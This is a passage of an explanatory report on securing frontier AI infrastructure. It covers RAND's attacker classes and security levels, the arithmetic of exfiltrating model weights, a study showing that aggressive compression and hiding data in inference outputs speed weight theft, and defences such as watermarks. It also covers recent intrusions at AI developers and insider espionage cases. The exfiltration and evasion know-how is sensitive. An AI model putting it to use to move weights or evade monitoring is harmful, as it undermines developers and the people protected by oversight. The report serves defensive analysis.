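# Protecting AI infrastructure from attack, and what governments can do to help frontier developers

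## What is protected, against whom, and how security is graded

AI infrastructure security means protecting the computers, files and research knowledge that companies use to build and run artificial intelligence. It mainly concerns a handful of firms, called frontier developers or frontier labs, that train models at or near the highest current capability. A trained model consists largely of its weights, which are the numbers it learned during training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. An attacker may try to steal the weights, corrupt them or the training data, or disable the computers.

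Governments have a role partly because people outside the company can be harmed when a dangerous model escapes its developer's control, and partly because some attackers are governments. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 experts from industry, government and research, and concluded that frontier developers face threats from states that no single company can handle. Three of the paper's twelve authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to those developers and, as they disclose, could gain business from the recommendations.

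### The parts of a training site

A frontier training site is one or more large buildings full of specialized computers. The calculations run on accelerators, which are chips that perform many simple arithmetic operations at once. One fast network connects the accelerators within each rack and another connects the racks, so that all the accelerators work together as a single machine.

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides this computing environment into four zones, following the model used for scientific supercomputers. The computing zone contains the accelerators. The storage zone holds training data and models on several tiers, from fast local disks to cheap bulk storage for raw text, video and audio. The access zone checks the identity of users and administrators and connects the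 site to outside networks. Administrators use the management zone to configure machines, schedule jobs and watch for faults. They do much of this work through the management plane, the separate controllers and networks used to start, update and repair machines. An intruder who controls the management plane may be able to control every machine it reaches.

The fence, building, power supply and cooling plant around the computers have their own control systems, which engineers call operational technology. Guo and Tomlinson leave all of this, along with suppliers and staff, to a companion project, although an attacker could start with any of it.

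One company seldom owns everything on this list. Google owns data centres, designs accelerators and trains its own models, but OpenAI and Anthropic have rented much of their capacity from cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. Under a typical rental, the cloud company runs the building, the guards and the management plane, while the developer controls its own software, its user accounts and the weights. Chip companies supply the accelerators and their low-level software, and electricity usually comes from a utility or a generating company. A developer that secures its own part well therefore still depends on the security of firms it does not control. This is presumably why *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, lists data centre operators and chip providers alongside AI developers and national security officials as participants in the institute's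 work on the strictest protections.

### Five assets and three goals

Weights attract the most attention because one file holds the result of very expensive training. RAND (2024), an American non-profit research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use stolen weights, a thief needs only the model's architecture (the structure fixed before training begins), which the weights may reveal, and computers to run the model. Running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or word fragments, by the estimate RAND used. The defender's one natural advantage is that frontier weights run to terabytes, which makes them hard to move unnoticed.

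During training the developer also saves checkpoints, copies of the weights that let a run resume after a failure. A late checkpoint may be worth nearly as much to a thief as the finished model, and a long run produces many.

Algorithmic insights, the knowledge of methods and designs that makes models better or cheaper to train, have no such bulk. Some fit into a few sentences, so *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's scheme to cover them. Developers scrape much of their training data from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so a rival can often collect something similar, and much of the data's value depends on its being uncorrupted. The last asset is computing capacity, which an attacker can use without permission or deny to its owner.

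Security engineers classify harms to these assets by which of three goals they defeat. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read something, and a spy who copies the weights out of the network (exfiltration) defeats it. Integrity means that nobody has made an unauthorised change. Data poisoning attacks integrity by planting material in training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. Availability means that the system works when its owner needs it, and sabotage of the power supply that halts a training run defeats it. A single intrusion can defeat all three goals, since a person with enough access can copy a checkpoint, alter it and then erase the original.

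### Why states want these assets, and why one defence does not serve for all

The most obvious motive is to save money, since a state that steals a model gets the product of a very large investment for the cost of the operation. It also gets a model that nobody else can supervise. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads the task force mentioned above, pointed out that whoever holds stolen weights can remove the safety training that the developer added before release. Research knowledge is useful beyond a single model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimated that better algorithms increase effective computing power roughly threefold a year, so a country short of advanced chips could use stolen methods to make up part of the shortage.

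Thiergart argued that a rival state remains a threat even after it has caught up and has little left to steal. If AI systems come to do much of the research that produces better AI systems, progress compounds, and a developer that loses weeks at the wrong moment may never recover them. Two evenly matched rivals would then have strong reason to sabotage each other, including by covert damage that gradually lowers performance and wastes resources. The argument depends on research automation bringing the rapid acceleration she expects, and she conceded that nobody knows how long a delay would have to be to prove decisive. Even a state that only partly accepts the argument could see some advantage in slowing a competitor down.

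Theft, corruption and destruction call for different defences. Defence against theft relies almost entirely on prevention, because nobody can recall a stolen copy of a model. The defender reduces the number of copies, the number of people who can reach them and the rate at which data can leave. If a model occupies two terabytes and hardware caps outgoing traffic at one megabyte a second, a thief using that channel would need about 23 days to copy it.

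Secrecy is little help against corruption. An attacker can plant material on a public web page long before a developer downloads it, without access to the data centre. The defender has to check where data and software came from and compare running systems with a trusted baseline. Protecting against destruction takes a third set of precautions: guards, spare parts, backup power, duplicate files and quick repair.

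These measures can work against each other. Keeping a second copy of the weights in another building protects against fire but gives a thief a second target, and RAND lists extra, less secure copies of sensitive data among the routes to theft. RAND's strictest benchmark puts security ahead of availability and forbids staff to connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to debug a critical failure. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* observes that a team also loses valuable computing time when it shuts machines down to contain an attacker.

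### RAND's classes of attacker and levels of security

The usual vocabulary for grading all this comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, the 2024 report already cited for its cost figures. Its scope is narrower than its later fame might suggest. The authors considered only the theft, copying or imitation of weights, and left integrity, availability and the secrecy of everything else aside. (A successor of August 2026, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, designs sites for running finished models and covers integrity as well as confidentiality.)

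The authors interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier companies and six of them government security specialists. They also searched the public record for real attacks. From this they compiled 38 attack vectors, distinct ways for an intruder to get closer to the weights, in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code on the developer's machines;
- obtaining or misusing existing passwords and other credentials;
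- undermining the access control system itself;
- bypassing that system, for instance through a badly configured server;
- attacks peculiar to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers;
- unusual access to data or networks, such as wiretaps or the faint signals that equipment gives off;
- physical entry, up to and including military seizure;
- compromise of suppliers;
- human intelligence, which covers bribery, extortion and the planting of recruits.

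An attack vector was included if there was evidence that it had been used, if most of the experts who commented considered it new but likely, or if several experts testified to cases outside the public record.

RAND then sorts attackers into five classes by operational capacity (OC), meaning the people, money, time and existing access that one operation can draw on. Each class has a matching security level (SL).

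| Attacker class | People and time | Budget for one operation | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
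| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from varied professions, one year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

The budgets understate the gap between criminals and states. An OC4 or OC5 operation starts with existing infrastructure, legal cover and the power to intercept communications. A state that has paid to develop an intrusion tool can reuse it for very little, so the tool's market price is a poor guide to what an attack costs. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, and reserves OC5 for the few operations that a state gives top priority.

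OC3 includes attackers as different as a disgruntled researcher and a ransomware gang. RAND groups them because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, though the measures overlap only in part. RAND therefore does not claim that SL2 stops insiders, though it counts them among the biggest risks to a system at that level.

For each level, RAND lists benchmark measures that experts thought roughly sufficient, and each list includes the measures from the levels below. SL1 consists of ordinary good practice, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login, and relies on the cloud provider for physical security. SL2 keeps the weights on servers and off personal devices. SL3 adds a programme against insider threats and lets authorised users reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. SL4 adds confidential computing, in which hardware keeps data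 encrypted and isolated from the host machine while a processor works on it. SL5 keeps the weights on a completely isolated network, except for production use, and requires eight independent layers of security, compared with two at SL3. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that a developer would probably need help from the national security community to do so.

RAND defines SL5 more cautiously than the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its class of attacker, or most of that class's operations. For SL5, RAND requires only that someone could plausibly claim this about the system.

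### Judgements in the form of numbers

To decide which measures belong at which security level, RAND asked its experts to rate how feasible each attack vector was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20 per cent, and each further point covers the next 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80 per cent. Measures against a vector start at the lowest level whose attacker scores above 1. Bribery, for example, scores 1 for OC1 and OC2 but 4 for OC3, so measures against it start at SL3. Planting a job candidate scores 1 up to OC3 and 3 for OC4, so measures against it start at SL4. Military takeover scores above 1 only for OC5. RAND used this rule as a starting point and adjusted the results in several rounds of consultation.

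The percentages are expert judgements, not measured frequencies. RAND describes each score as a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. Each score is for one attempt by the most capable member of the class against an average technology company with SL1 defences (plus the particular defence, if the vector involves defeating one). Success means a step towards the weights, and a thief may need several such steps. A 5 for social engineering (tricking employees) therefore does not mean that a criminal gang has an 80 per cent chance of stealing a model.

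RAND's scoring can also understate risk. It treats a score of 1 as "likely infeasible", yet that band includes attacks with up to a 20 per cent chance of success. If an attack has a 5 per cent chance of working and attackers make 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64 per cent. RAND notes that repetition raises the odds, but its rule for assigning measures does not account for this. The counts are also approximate. The report's table shows nine vectors that score 1 for OC3 and higher for a state attacker, while the text gives eight and an introductory summary gives "about a dozen".

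The scale is more reliable at its lower levels than at the top. The experts largely agreed about attackers up to OC3 and about the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2, but they disagreed sharply about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Several said that digital weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, which others thought unnecessary or impractical. Evidence is also scarcest at the top, because the great majority of the best-resourced state attacks that many of the national security experts knew of had never become public. RAND concluded that its estimates could well be too low. It also assumed that a state attacker would be foreign and working in secret, and warned that a developer would have a much harder task if its own government were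 prepared to use force or espionage at home.

So it is fairly clear what a company means when it says it has reached SL2, but informed people disagree about claims to have reached SL4. RAND said in 2024 that the levels were not meant to serve as a standard, but people working on standards have adopted them anyway. A first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart et al., 2026) came out in May. In July, NIST (2026) published the programme for a workshop on AI data centre security, which includes a talk on a "RAND SL3 Standard" and another on SL5.

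## Theft of model weights

To steal a frontier model over a network, an attacker has to get into the developer's systems, reach a machine that holds the weights, move the file out and run the model on other hardware. The defender can prevent the theft by stopping any one of these steps. A very able attacker with an independent 80 per cent chance of success at each step would complete the theft about 41 per cent of the time. In practice, intruders get into large companies fairly often, and a developer can do almost nothing after the file has left, so the best chances to stop a theft come when the attacker is trying to reach the weights or move them out.

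### Getting in

Small teams broke into two leading developers in 2026 without the resources of a state. In July, three researchers from Hacktron AI, a security firm in India, started from OpenAI's public developer forum and reached the company's internal code repository in less than 72 hours. They spent under $3,000 on AI services, according to Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026). One of their tools was an Anthropic model, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) describes the work as security testing, and OpenAI paid the team a $6,500 reward.

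In October a start-up called Cathedral got into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in under 12 hours through flaws in software that Anthropic buys from outside suppliers. It read meeting transcripts, salaries and staff messages about the company's most advanced models. Cathedral had already spent several days trying to get through software that Anthropic protects directly, according to РБК-Україна's *Пробили захист за 12 годин* (2026), which relays the same Washington Post investigation as Infobae.

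Anthropic says that Cathedral reached neither the weights nor the source code. The evidence is not enough to support Infobae's conclusion that the protections around the models stopped the year's intrusions. Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum, and a tester who stops early reveals little about how far a hostile team could get given months. Both companies also have an interest in their own version of events. Cathedral sells security services, and Anthropic accuses it of exaggerating the implications.

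At this first step, a defender can watch for unfamiliar logins, accounts that suddenly use new tools and odd behaviour by suppliers' software. Anthropic says its monitoring detected some of Cathedral's activity before the start-up reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. By then Cathedral had already read the files. A response too slow to protect a salary list might still save the weights, because they take much longer to move. But an office network is still useful to a weight thief, because staff messages can reveal who has access to a model and which systems hold it.

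### Reaching the weights

An intruder in the office network still needs an account or a machine with permission to read the weights. RAND points out that most people who work with a model don't need to read the weights freely. They send the model text and get text back. A request to copy the whole file is therefore unusual enough to raise an alarm, and the developer can require a second person to approve it. The developer can also plant decoys, such as a false weight file that no honest employee has any reason to open.

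These controls have to cover every copy of the weights. RAND considers five environments that may each hold them: the training cluster, research on finished models, the company's internal use, the public service, and sites where another organisation runs the model. Training also produces checkpoints. A run that kept one a day for three months would leave about 90, and a thief would need only one good checkpoint. RAND's list for SL2 already includes confining copies to a limited number of monitored systems, because many of the other controls depend on it.

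Inference, which means running a finished model for its users, exposes the weights to theft differently from training. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in the memory of working servers, gives two reasons. First, the developer has to spread inference over rented accelerators, shared data centres and many locations, and each group of machines that runs the full model needs a working copy of the weights. Second, these copies stay the same across millions of requests. A thief can therefore copy one piece today and the next a month later, whereas pieces copied on different days of training would not fit together because the weights change at every step.

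A developer can isolate a training cluster fairly strictly, but an inference server has to send answers to the outside world constantly, and a thief can hide stolen weights in that traffic.

### Moving the file out

The size of the file now begins to help the defender. The time needed to send it is

T = 8S / (c × r)

where T is the time in seconds, S is the size of the file in bytes, c is the factor by which the thief compresses it and r is the outbound rate in bits per second. The 8 converts bytes to bits.

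A model's weights are made up of individual numbers called parameters. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. At one megabit per second, a thief would need about 185 days to send the file. If the thief first compressed it to one-sixteenth of its size, the transfer would take about 12 days.

At one gigabit a second, an attacker can copy out even 2 terabytes of uncompressed weights in under four and a half hours. Their size therefore protects them only if the developer keeps the outbound rate low, for instance with hardware limits, or notices the transfer in time. Size also doesn't stop someone who can carry out a storage drive, since a 2-terabyte drive fits in a pocket.

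The value of c depends on how much the developer has already compressed the model. Developers often run models at half or a quarter of their original size to save money. If each of the trillion parameters already takes up half a byte, the file is 0.5 terabytes and takes about 46 days to transfer at one megabit a second. A thief who compresses the model to a sixteenth of its original size, at two bytes per parameter, makes this file only four times smaller, and the transfer takes the same 12 days.

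*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) considers an attacker who already controls an inference server and tries to send the weights out through it. The defender benefits because the weights are large and because the server should do little besides multiply matrices and send text, so any other activity stands out. The attacker benefits from the enormous number of requests that legitimate users make every day, because a little stolen data spread over many ordinary answers is hard to detect. The paper does not cover other ways to steal the weights, such as uploading them through a developer's laptop or taking the server itself.

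### How much compression helps the thief

In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) studied how far a thief could compress a model's weights. A company that compresses a model for its own use needs it to stay fast and accurate, but a thief can accept a file that is damaged and slow to unpack, then repair the model with some further training. The researchers expected this freedom to allow much stronger compression.

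In this threat model, the attacker has already broken into an inference server and can read the unencrypted weights, but is not an insider and cannot physically carry data out. The defender inspects all outgoing traffic and allows only as much as customers need, so the attacker has to hide the stolen data inside the model's ordinary answers to accounts the attacker controls. An incomplete copy is assumed to be worth far less than a complete one, and the theft fails if the defender notices it before it is finished.

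The experiments used two small open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. Each model was compressed to several sizes, trained further to restore its performance, and tested on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects on which guessing scores about 25 per cent.

| Model | Bits per parameter | Compression | Exam score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 16 (original) | none | 56.5 |
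| | 2.03 | 8 times | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 14 times | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 28 times | 48.4 |
| 7 billion parameters | 16 (original) | none | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 5 times | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 7 times | 61.2 |
| | 1.5 | 11 times | 48.5 |

The smaller model supports the main claim. At 1.15 bits per parameter it lost only 1.6 points, although the paper rounds the compression up from 14 times to 16. When a leading method designed for ordinary use compressed the model to the same size, it scored no better than guessing. The repair took one billion tokens of training, about 0.014 per cent of what Alibaba had used to train the original model. The exam somewhat understates the damage from compression. On ordinary web text, the repaired model's error was 3.69, compared with 3.28 for the original. This is about as uncertain as choosing the next token from 40 equally likely candidates, rather than 27.

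The 7-billion-parameter model did worse. At 11 times compression it lost 22 points, and at the two milder settings the new method performed about as well as the existing one. Brown and colleagues gave this model only 50 million tokens of repair training, a twentieth of what the smaller one received, so it isn't clear whether it did worse because it was harder to compress or because it got less repair training.

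This matters because the paper's highest figures depend on larger models being easier to compress. The paper suggests that a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta might be compressed 160 times, but that estimate is based on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, not on a full test of whether the model still worked. These results can't yet be used to estimate a figure for a frontier model. There is fair evidence for compression of about 14 times on one very small model, while 100 times is a conjecture.

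### From months to days

Brown and colleagues estimated how long it would take to steal a compressed copy of a model like GPT-4, which they took to have 1.8 trillion parameters. They assumed that the thief compresses the file by a factor of 32, controls up to 200,000 of the service's 100 million daily users, and can use up to a tenth of the data those users receive. The table gives the transfer times at these upper limits.

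| What an average user receives each day | Uncompressed | Compressed 32 times |
|---|---|---|
| Text | about 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 4 days |
| Text, one image and half an hour of voice | 6 days | 4.5 hours |
| All of these and half an hour of video | 4 hours | 7 minutes |

The second row matches the paper's headline result, a fall in the time needed for theft from months to days. But the kind of output matters even more than compression. Adding one image a day to the text makes the theft about 50 times faster, and going from text alone to video makes it nearly 40,000 times faster. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the servers that hold the language model apart from the modules that produce images, voice and video, so that the machines with the weights need only a low-bandwidth connection. Where a product allows that separation, it could slow theft by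 far more than compression speeds it up.

A shorter transfer also gives the defender fewer chances to notice it. If the defender has a fixed chance p of detecting the theft on any one day, the thief has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of finishing unnoticed after n days. Brown and colleagues set p at 0.1 per cent. Compression then raises the thief's chance of success from about 0.2 per cent to 83 per cent on a text-only service, but only from 89 to over 99 per cent with images.

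These chances depend heavily on p, and at 0.1 per cent a day the defender would take nearly three years, on average, to notice the theft. At 1 per cent a day, the thief's chance with the compressed file on a text-only service falls from 83 per cent to about 15 per cent. The assumption of 200,000 accounts also favours the thief. With 2,000, every time in the table is 100 times longer, and the four-day theft takes a year. The model also omits two difficulties for the thief, both acknowledged in the paper: a busier attacker is easier to detect, and compressing the weights on the defender's own server takes heavy computation. Compression of 32 times is also slightly beyond anything in the paper's exam results. The paper makes a convincing case that any estimate of the risk should include compression, but its times are closer to a worst case than to a forecast.

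### Defences that alter the weights themselves

Brown and colleagues also tested three ways of altering the weights to make theft harder to carry out or easier to trace. The first was extra training to make a model less compressible. It made compression only 3 to 10 per cent less effective, which would add at most about a day to a 12-day transfer.

The second defence would give inference servers some of the protection that training clusters have by accident. The developer keeps replacing the weights with different but equivalent numbers, so the model behaves the same but fragments stolen on different days no longer match. The paper shows mathematically that an attacker could undo much of this. A working version of one layer could be recovered with few resources, though rebuilding the entire model at once proved much harder. The defence might delay a thief, but a developer should not rely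 on it.

The third was a forensic watermark, a hidden record in the weights of where and when a copy was made. Adding it to a layer took a tenth of a second on one accelerator, and it could still be read without error after further training. The researchers considered this the most promising of the three. But a watermark does not prevent theft, and the developer needs the stolen weights to read it. The developer may get them if a criminal publishes them, but not if an intelligence service runs the model in a closed facility. The durability test was also light. It used 1.2 million tokens of further training, compared with the billion used to repair the compressed 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the researchers did not try to remove the mark deliberately.

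### What the thief gains and still lacks

Holding the weights of a 2-terabyte model takes at least 25 accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and running it takes some more memory for computation. A state can easily get that many accelerators, and a well-funded criminal group could probably rent them. The need for hardware is therefore a weak barrier to running one copy of a stolen model.

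Anthropic has been able to ban and report accounts that misused its models because the models run on systems it oversees. A thief who runs stolen weights elsewhere has no account to ban, and is in much the same position as anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights. The cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos told CBS News that the safeguards on such models are "effectively meaningless" (*Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*). Secret theft is worse than open release in one respect, because defenders do not get the model too. More than 70 companies argued in a July 2026 letter that open models strengthen defenders, who can study them and use them to find flaws.

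Computing power limits how much a thief can do with a stolen model. The United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. A United Nations report cited in Mint's *Behind the Nvidia affair sits a vast Chinese spying machine* puts 75 per cent of the capacity of the 500 largest AI supercomputers in the United States and 15 per cent in China, a ratio of five to one. The two figures presumably count different machines. On either estimate, a Chinese thief could run a stolen American model, but not as many copies of it as its owner could. This would matter most if states came to use models as automated researchers, because the number of copies would then affect the pace of progress.

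A thief who takes the file also doesn't get the engineers who built the model, the experiments that failed, or the next model. 80,000 Hours estimates that the best Chinese models score about as well as the best American ones did six and a half months earlier. A Chinese developer that acquired today's best American model would gain roughly that much time, and would then have to improve on the model alone or steal again. But it could keep training the stolen model, or use the model's answers to train others, without anyone limiting how many questions it asked.

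### The public record

As of December 2025 nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review written for governments. Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed one since. The review mentions other breaches at leading AI companies, including an intrusion into Microsoft's email systems.

RAND points to at least one irreversible leak, and perhaps a second, of a model that ranked among the best then available, citing press reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China’s Nation-State Hacking Operations* reports that Chinese state-linked groups have tried to steal proprietary AI research and models. Citing Google research from September 2026, it adds that the groups' targets extend well beyond AI companies.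 In July 2026 intruders got into the internal systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, but the company found no evidence of tampering with its public models, according to The Indian Express' *Hugging Face confirms data breach by AI agent*.

The absence of a confirmed theft is weaker evidence that none has occurred than it may seem. Copying leaves the original in place, so the victim may not notice anything. According to RAND, most intrusions by persistent, well-resourced attackers go undiscovered for years. A theft from 2025 might therefore not surface until the end of the decade. A developer that discovers a theft has commercial reasons not to disclose it, and a state that holds a stolen model has strong reasons to hide it.

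The lack of publicly known thefts is reassuring only if such thefts usually become public. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that some state has already stolen a frontier model, and that such a theft would have had a 10 per cent chance of coming to light by now. Hearing of no case should lower the 20 per cent estimate only to about 18 per cent. Criminals are more likely to reveal themselves, since they would probably demand a ransom or offer copies for sale. If their thefts had an 80 per cent chance of coming to light, hearing of no case would lower a 20 per cent estimate to about 5 per cent. The lack of known cases is therefore fairly good evidence that no gang has stolen and sold a frontier model, but poor evidence that no intelligence service has stolen one.

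In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accused six Chinese companies of using US models' answers to copy the models' abilities (distillation) on an industrial scale. A company that already had the weights would have much less reason to do this. This is some evidence that stolen weights are not circulating widely among Chinese developers, but an intelligence service could have a copy and not share it, since every additional user would make exposure more likely.

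## Theft of research secrets by insiders, spies and copying

A developer can lose much of its lead without losing any weights, because a thief can use stolen methods to improve every model they train afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to make it more useful and better behaved. Someone who had stolen this technique before its publication could have improved any language model they were able to train.

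A thief needs computers, data and engineers to use a method, so its value depends on who gets it. A rough calculation shows what secrets might be worth to a country short of chips. The threefold yearly gain from better methods, an estimate based on language models from 2012 to 2023, is roughly the same as halving the computing needed for a given level of performance every eight months. If stolen methods are m months ahead of the thief's own, they multiply the thief's effective computing power by

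2^(m/8)

The two estimates given earlier put the American lead over China in computing power at five to one and 16 to one. A thief would need methods about 19 months ahead of its own to offset a fivefold shortage, and 32 months ahead to offset a sixteenfold one. One theft is unlikely to yield that much, especially as researchers have published many of the methods behind this trend. A well-placed source who kept supplying secrets for years would be more valuable.

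### Why ideas are harder to guard than weights

A developer can keep weights on a few servers, but its staff need to know its research ideas to do their work. The recipe for a training run may exist in code, in an internal document and in the memory of the people who wrote it, and a thief needs only one of these. Staff also discuss their methods in chat, which an intruder can read. This happened at OpenAI in a 2023 breach, which the company did not report at the time.

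Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify four properties that affect how hard an insight is to protect: its size, the number of people who need it, where it is kept, and whether outsiders can detect it by studying the product. They found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to protect. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, was among the most valuable ideas in the field, yet its central mechanism is simple enough to explain in a short conversation. Experts told the researchers that such an idea could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

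Their report, which RAND published in July 2026, lists 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories as the 2024 study of weights. Six are new:

- drawing information out of employees in conversation (elicitation);
- former employees who take knowledge with them;
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder;
- surveillance from outside the building;
- surveillance from inside it;
- poisoned training data that makes a model gather secrets for later removal.

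The ratings came from 20 experts, ten of whom attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. They judged each attack feasible or not, and the researchers converted the totals to a five-point scale. A high score therefore means the experts agreed that an attack was feasible, not that it would probably succeed. The experts thought that even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. They worried most about human intelligence, in which they included staff who give secrets away by accident.

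### What each level asks of a company

The report defines five insight security levels (ISLs), one for each of RAND's five classes of attacker. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it and those for protecting model weights at the same level.

| Level and attacker | Examples of what it adds | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1: amateurs | Private copies of AI tools for internal tests; intrusion detection | Very small |
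| ISL2: opportunistic professionals | Encrypted devices; sensitive research shared only with teams that need it; exit procedures for leavers | Small |
| ISL3: criminal groups and insiders | Formal secrecy labels and compartments; monitoring for unusual staff behaviour; no personal devices for research | Noticeable |
| ISL4: most state operations | Research networks with no outside connection; soundproof rooms; travel rules; staff must report relationships | Reshapes the organisation |
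| ISL5: top-priority state operations | Isolated, hardened buildings; cleared staff or an equivalent check; no remote work; living quarters on site | Severe, with no exceptions even when systems fail |

Most of the added protection comes from compartments, which divide research so that nobody needs to know all of it. At ISL2 the company does this informally. At ISL3 it defines the compartments and uses software to control access, and at ISL4 it separates them with encryption, so that a planted employee can reach only one. At ISL5 nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

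Many advances in AI research come from combining ideas from different areas, so a company that divides its researchers too finely may protect its existing secrets but discover fewer new ones. The experts mostly agreed about what high security would require and how much it would disrupt work, but disagreed about whether the protection was worth the disruption. Some cybersecurity specialists also doubted that measures such as soundproofing were worth the money, while most experts from the intelligence world considered them essential for defending against states.

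RAND does not say which level each secret needs, and a company could reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2. ISL3 seems a sensible minimum for a frontier developer's most valuable methods because it is the first level meant to stop a dishonest employee. RAND thinks companies can probably start working towards it now, while ISL4 and ISL5 may take years of preparation and some government help.

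### The conviction of a Google engineer

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. An FBI official called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

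Trial evidence showed that Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material from Google's network to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another. He pitched investors on an AI supercomputer he would build by adapting Google's technology. In December 2023 he downloaded the files to his own computer and resigned within two weeks.

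The jury found that the secrets concerned the hardware and software of Google's AI data centres, including its own accelerators, a network card and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Most of this falls outside RAND's definition of algorithmic insights, which excludes computing hardware. But Ding could have taken training methods just as easily in the same way, and he had been copying files for about 11 months without being stopped. RAND's ISL3 measures include monitoring for unusual behaviour and software that blocks confidential files from leaving the company, either of which might have exposed him sooner.

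Stealing trade secrets is economic espionage if the thief intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government or a body it controls, even if that government did not ask for it. The evidence against Ding included his application to a government-sponsored talent plan in Shanghai, in which he promised to help China reach an international level of computing infrastructure. Prosecutors also showed that he intended to help two entities controlled by the Chinese state. An FBI official said he stole the secrets "on behalf of China's government", which goes further than the evidence the department describes. The maximum sentence is 15 years in prison for each espionage count and ten years for each trade-secret count.

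### The recorder at OpenAI

A second San Francisco case has not reached trial. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden behind a television in an executive conference room. On 9 October, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national who had been an engineer there since July 2025, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The criminal complaint alleges that security cameras showed him on several dates near the room, where he was not authorized to attend meetings. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, and it filmed him checking behind the television, according to AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*. Staff found a second recorder in a bag that also held his identification.

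The 27 October indictment charges him only with intercepting conversations, not with trade secret theft or economic espionage, as Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* points out. He has pleaded not guilty and faces up to five years in prison.

The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* describes broader allegations that prosecutors made in a filing of 23 November. They said Alfozan's computer held hundreds of audio files, including dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings or conversations from throughout September, and that many involved what may be trade secrets. They also said his phone held a photograph of a confidential document about a partnership with another company. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, citing the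 Financial Times, puts the recordings at more than 160 hours and says they include at least one meeting between OpenAI and a foreign government.

OpenAI determined that the device had been in place for about two days when staff found it. But if prosecutors are right about the dates of the recordings, the eavesdropping had already been going on for weeks.

The case also shows how little storage secrets can need. At 150 words a minute, 160 hours of continuous speech comes to 1.44 million words, or roughly 9 megabytes of text. At one megabit a second, a thief could send out the transcript in just over a minute, compared with 185 days for 2 terabytes of weights. Limits on outgoing traffic do a lot to protect weights but would be almost useless for a file this small. OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, but those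 categories don't include what people say in meetings.

### The question of a foreign state

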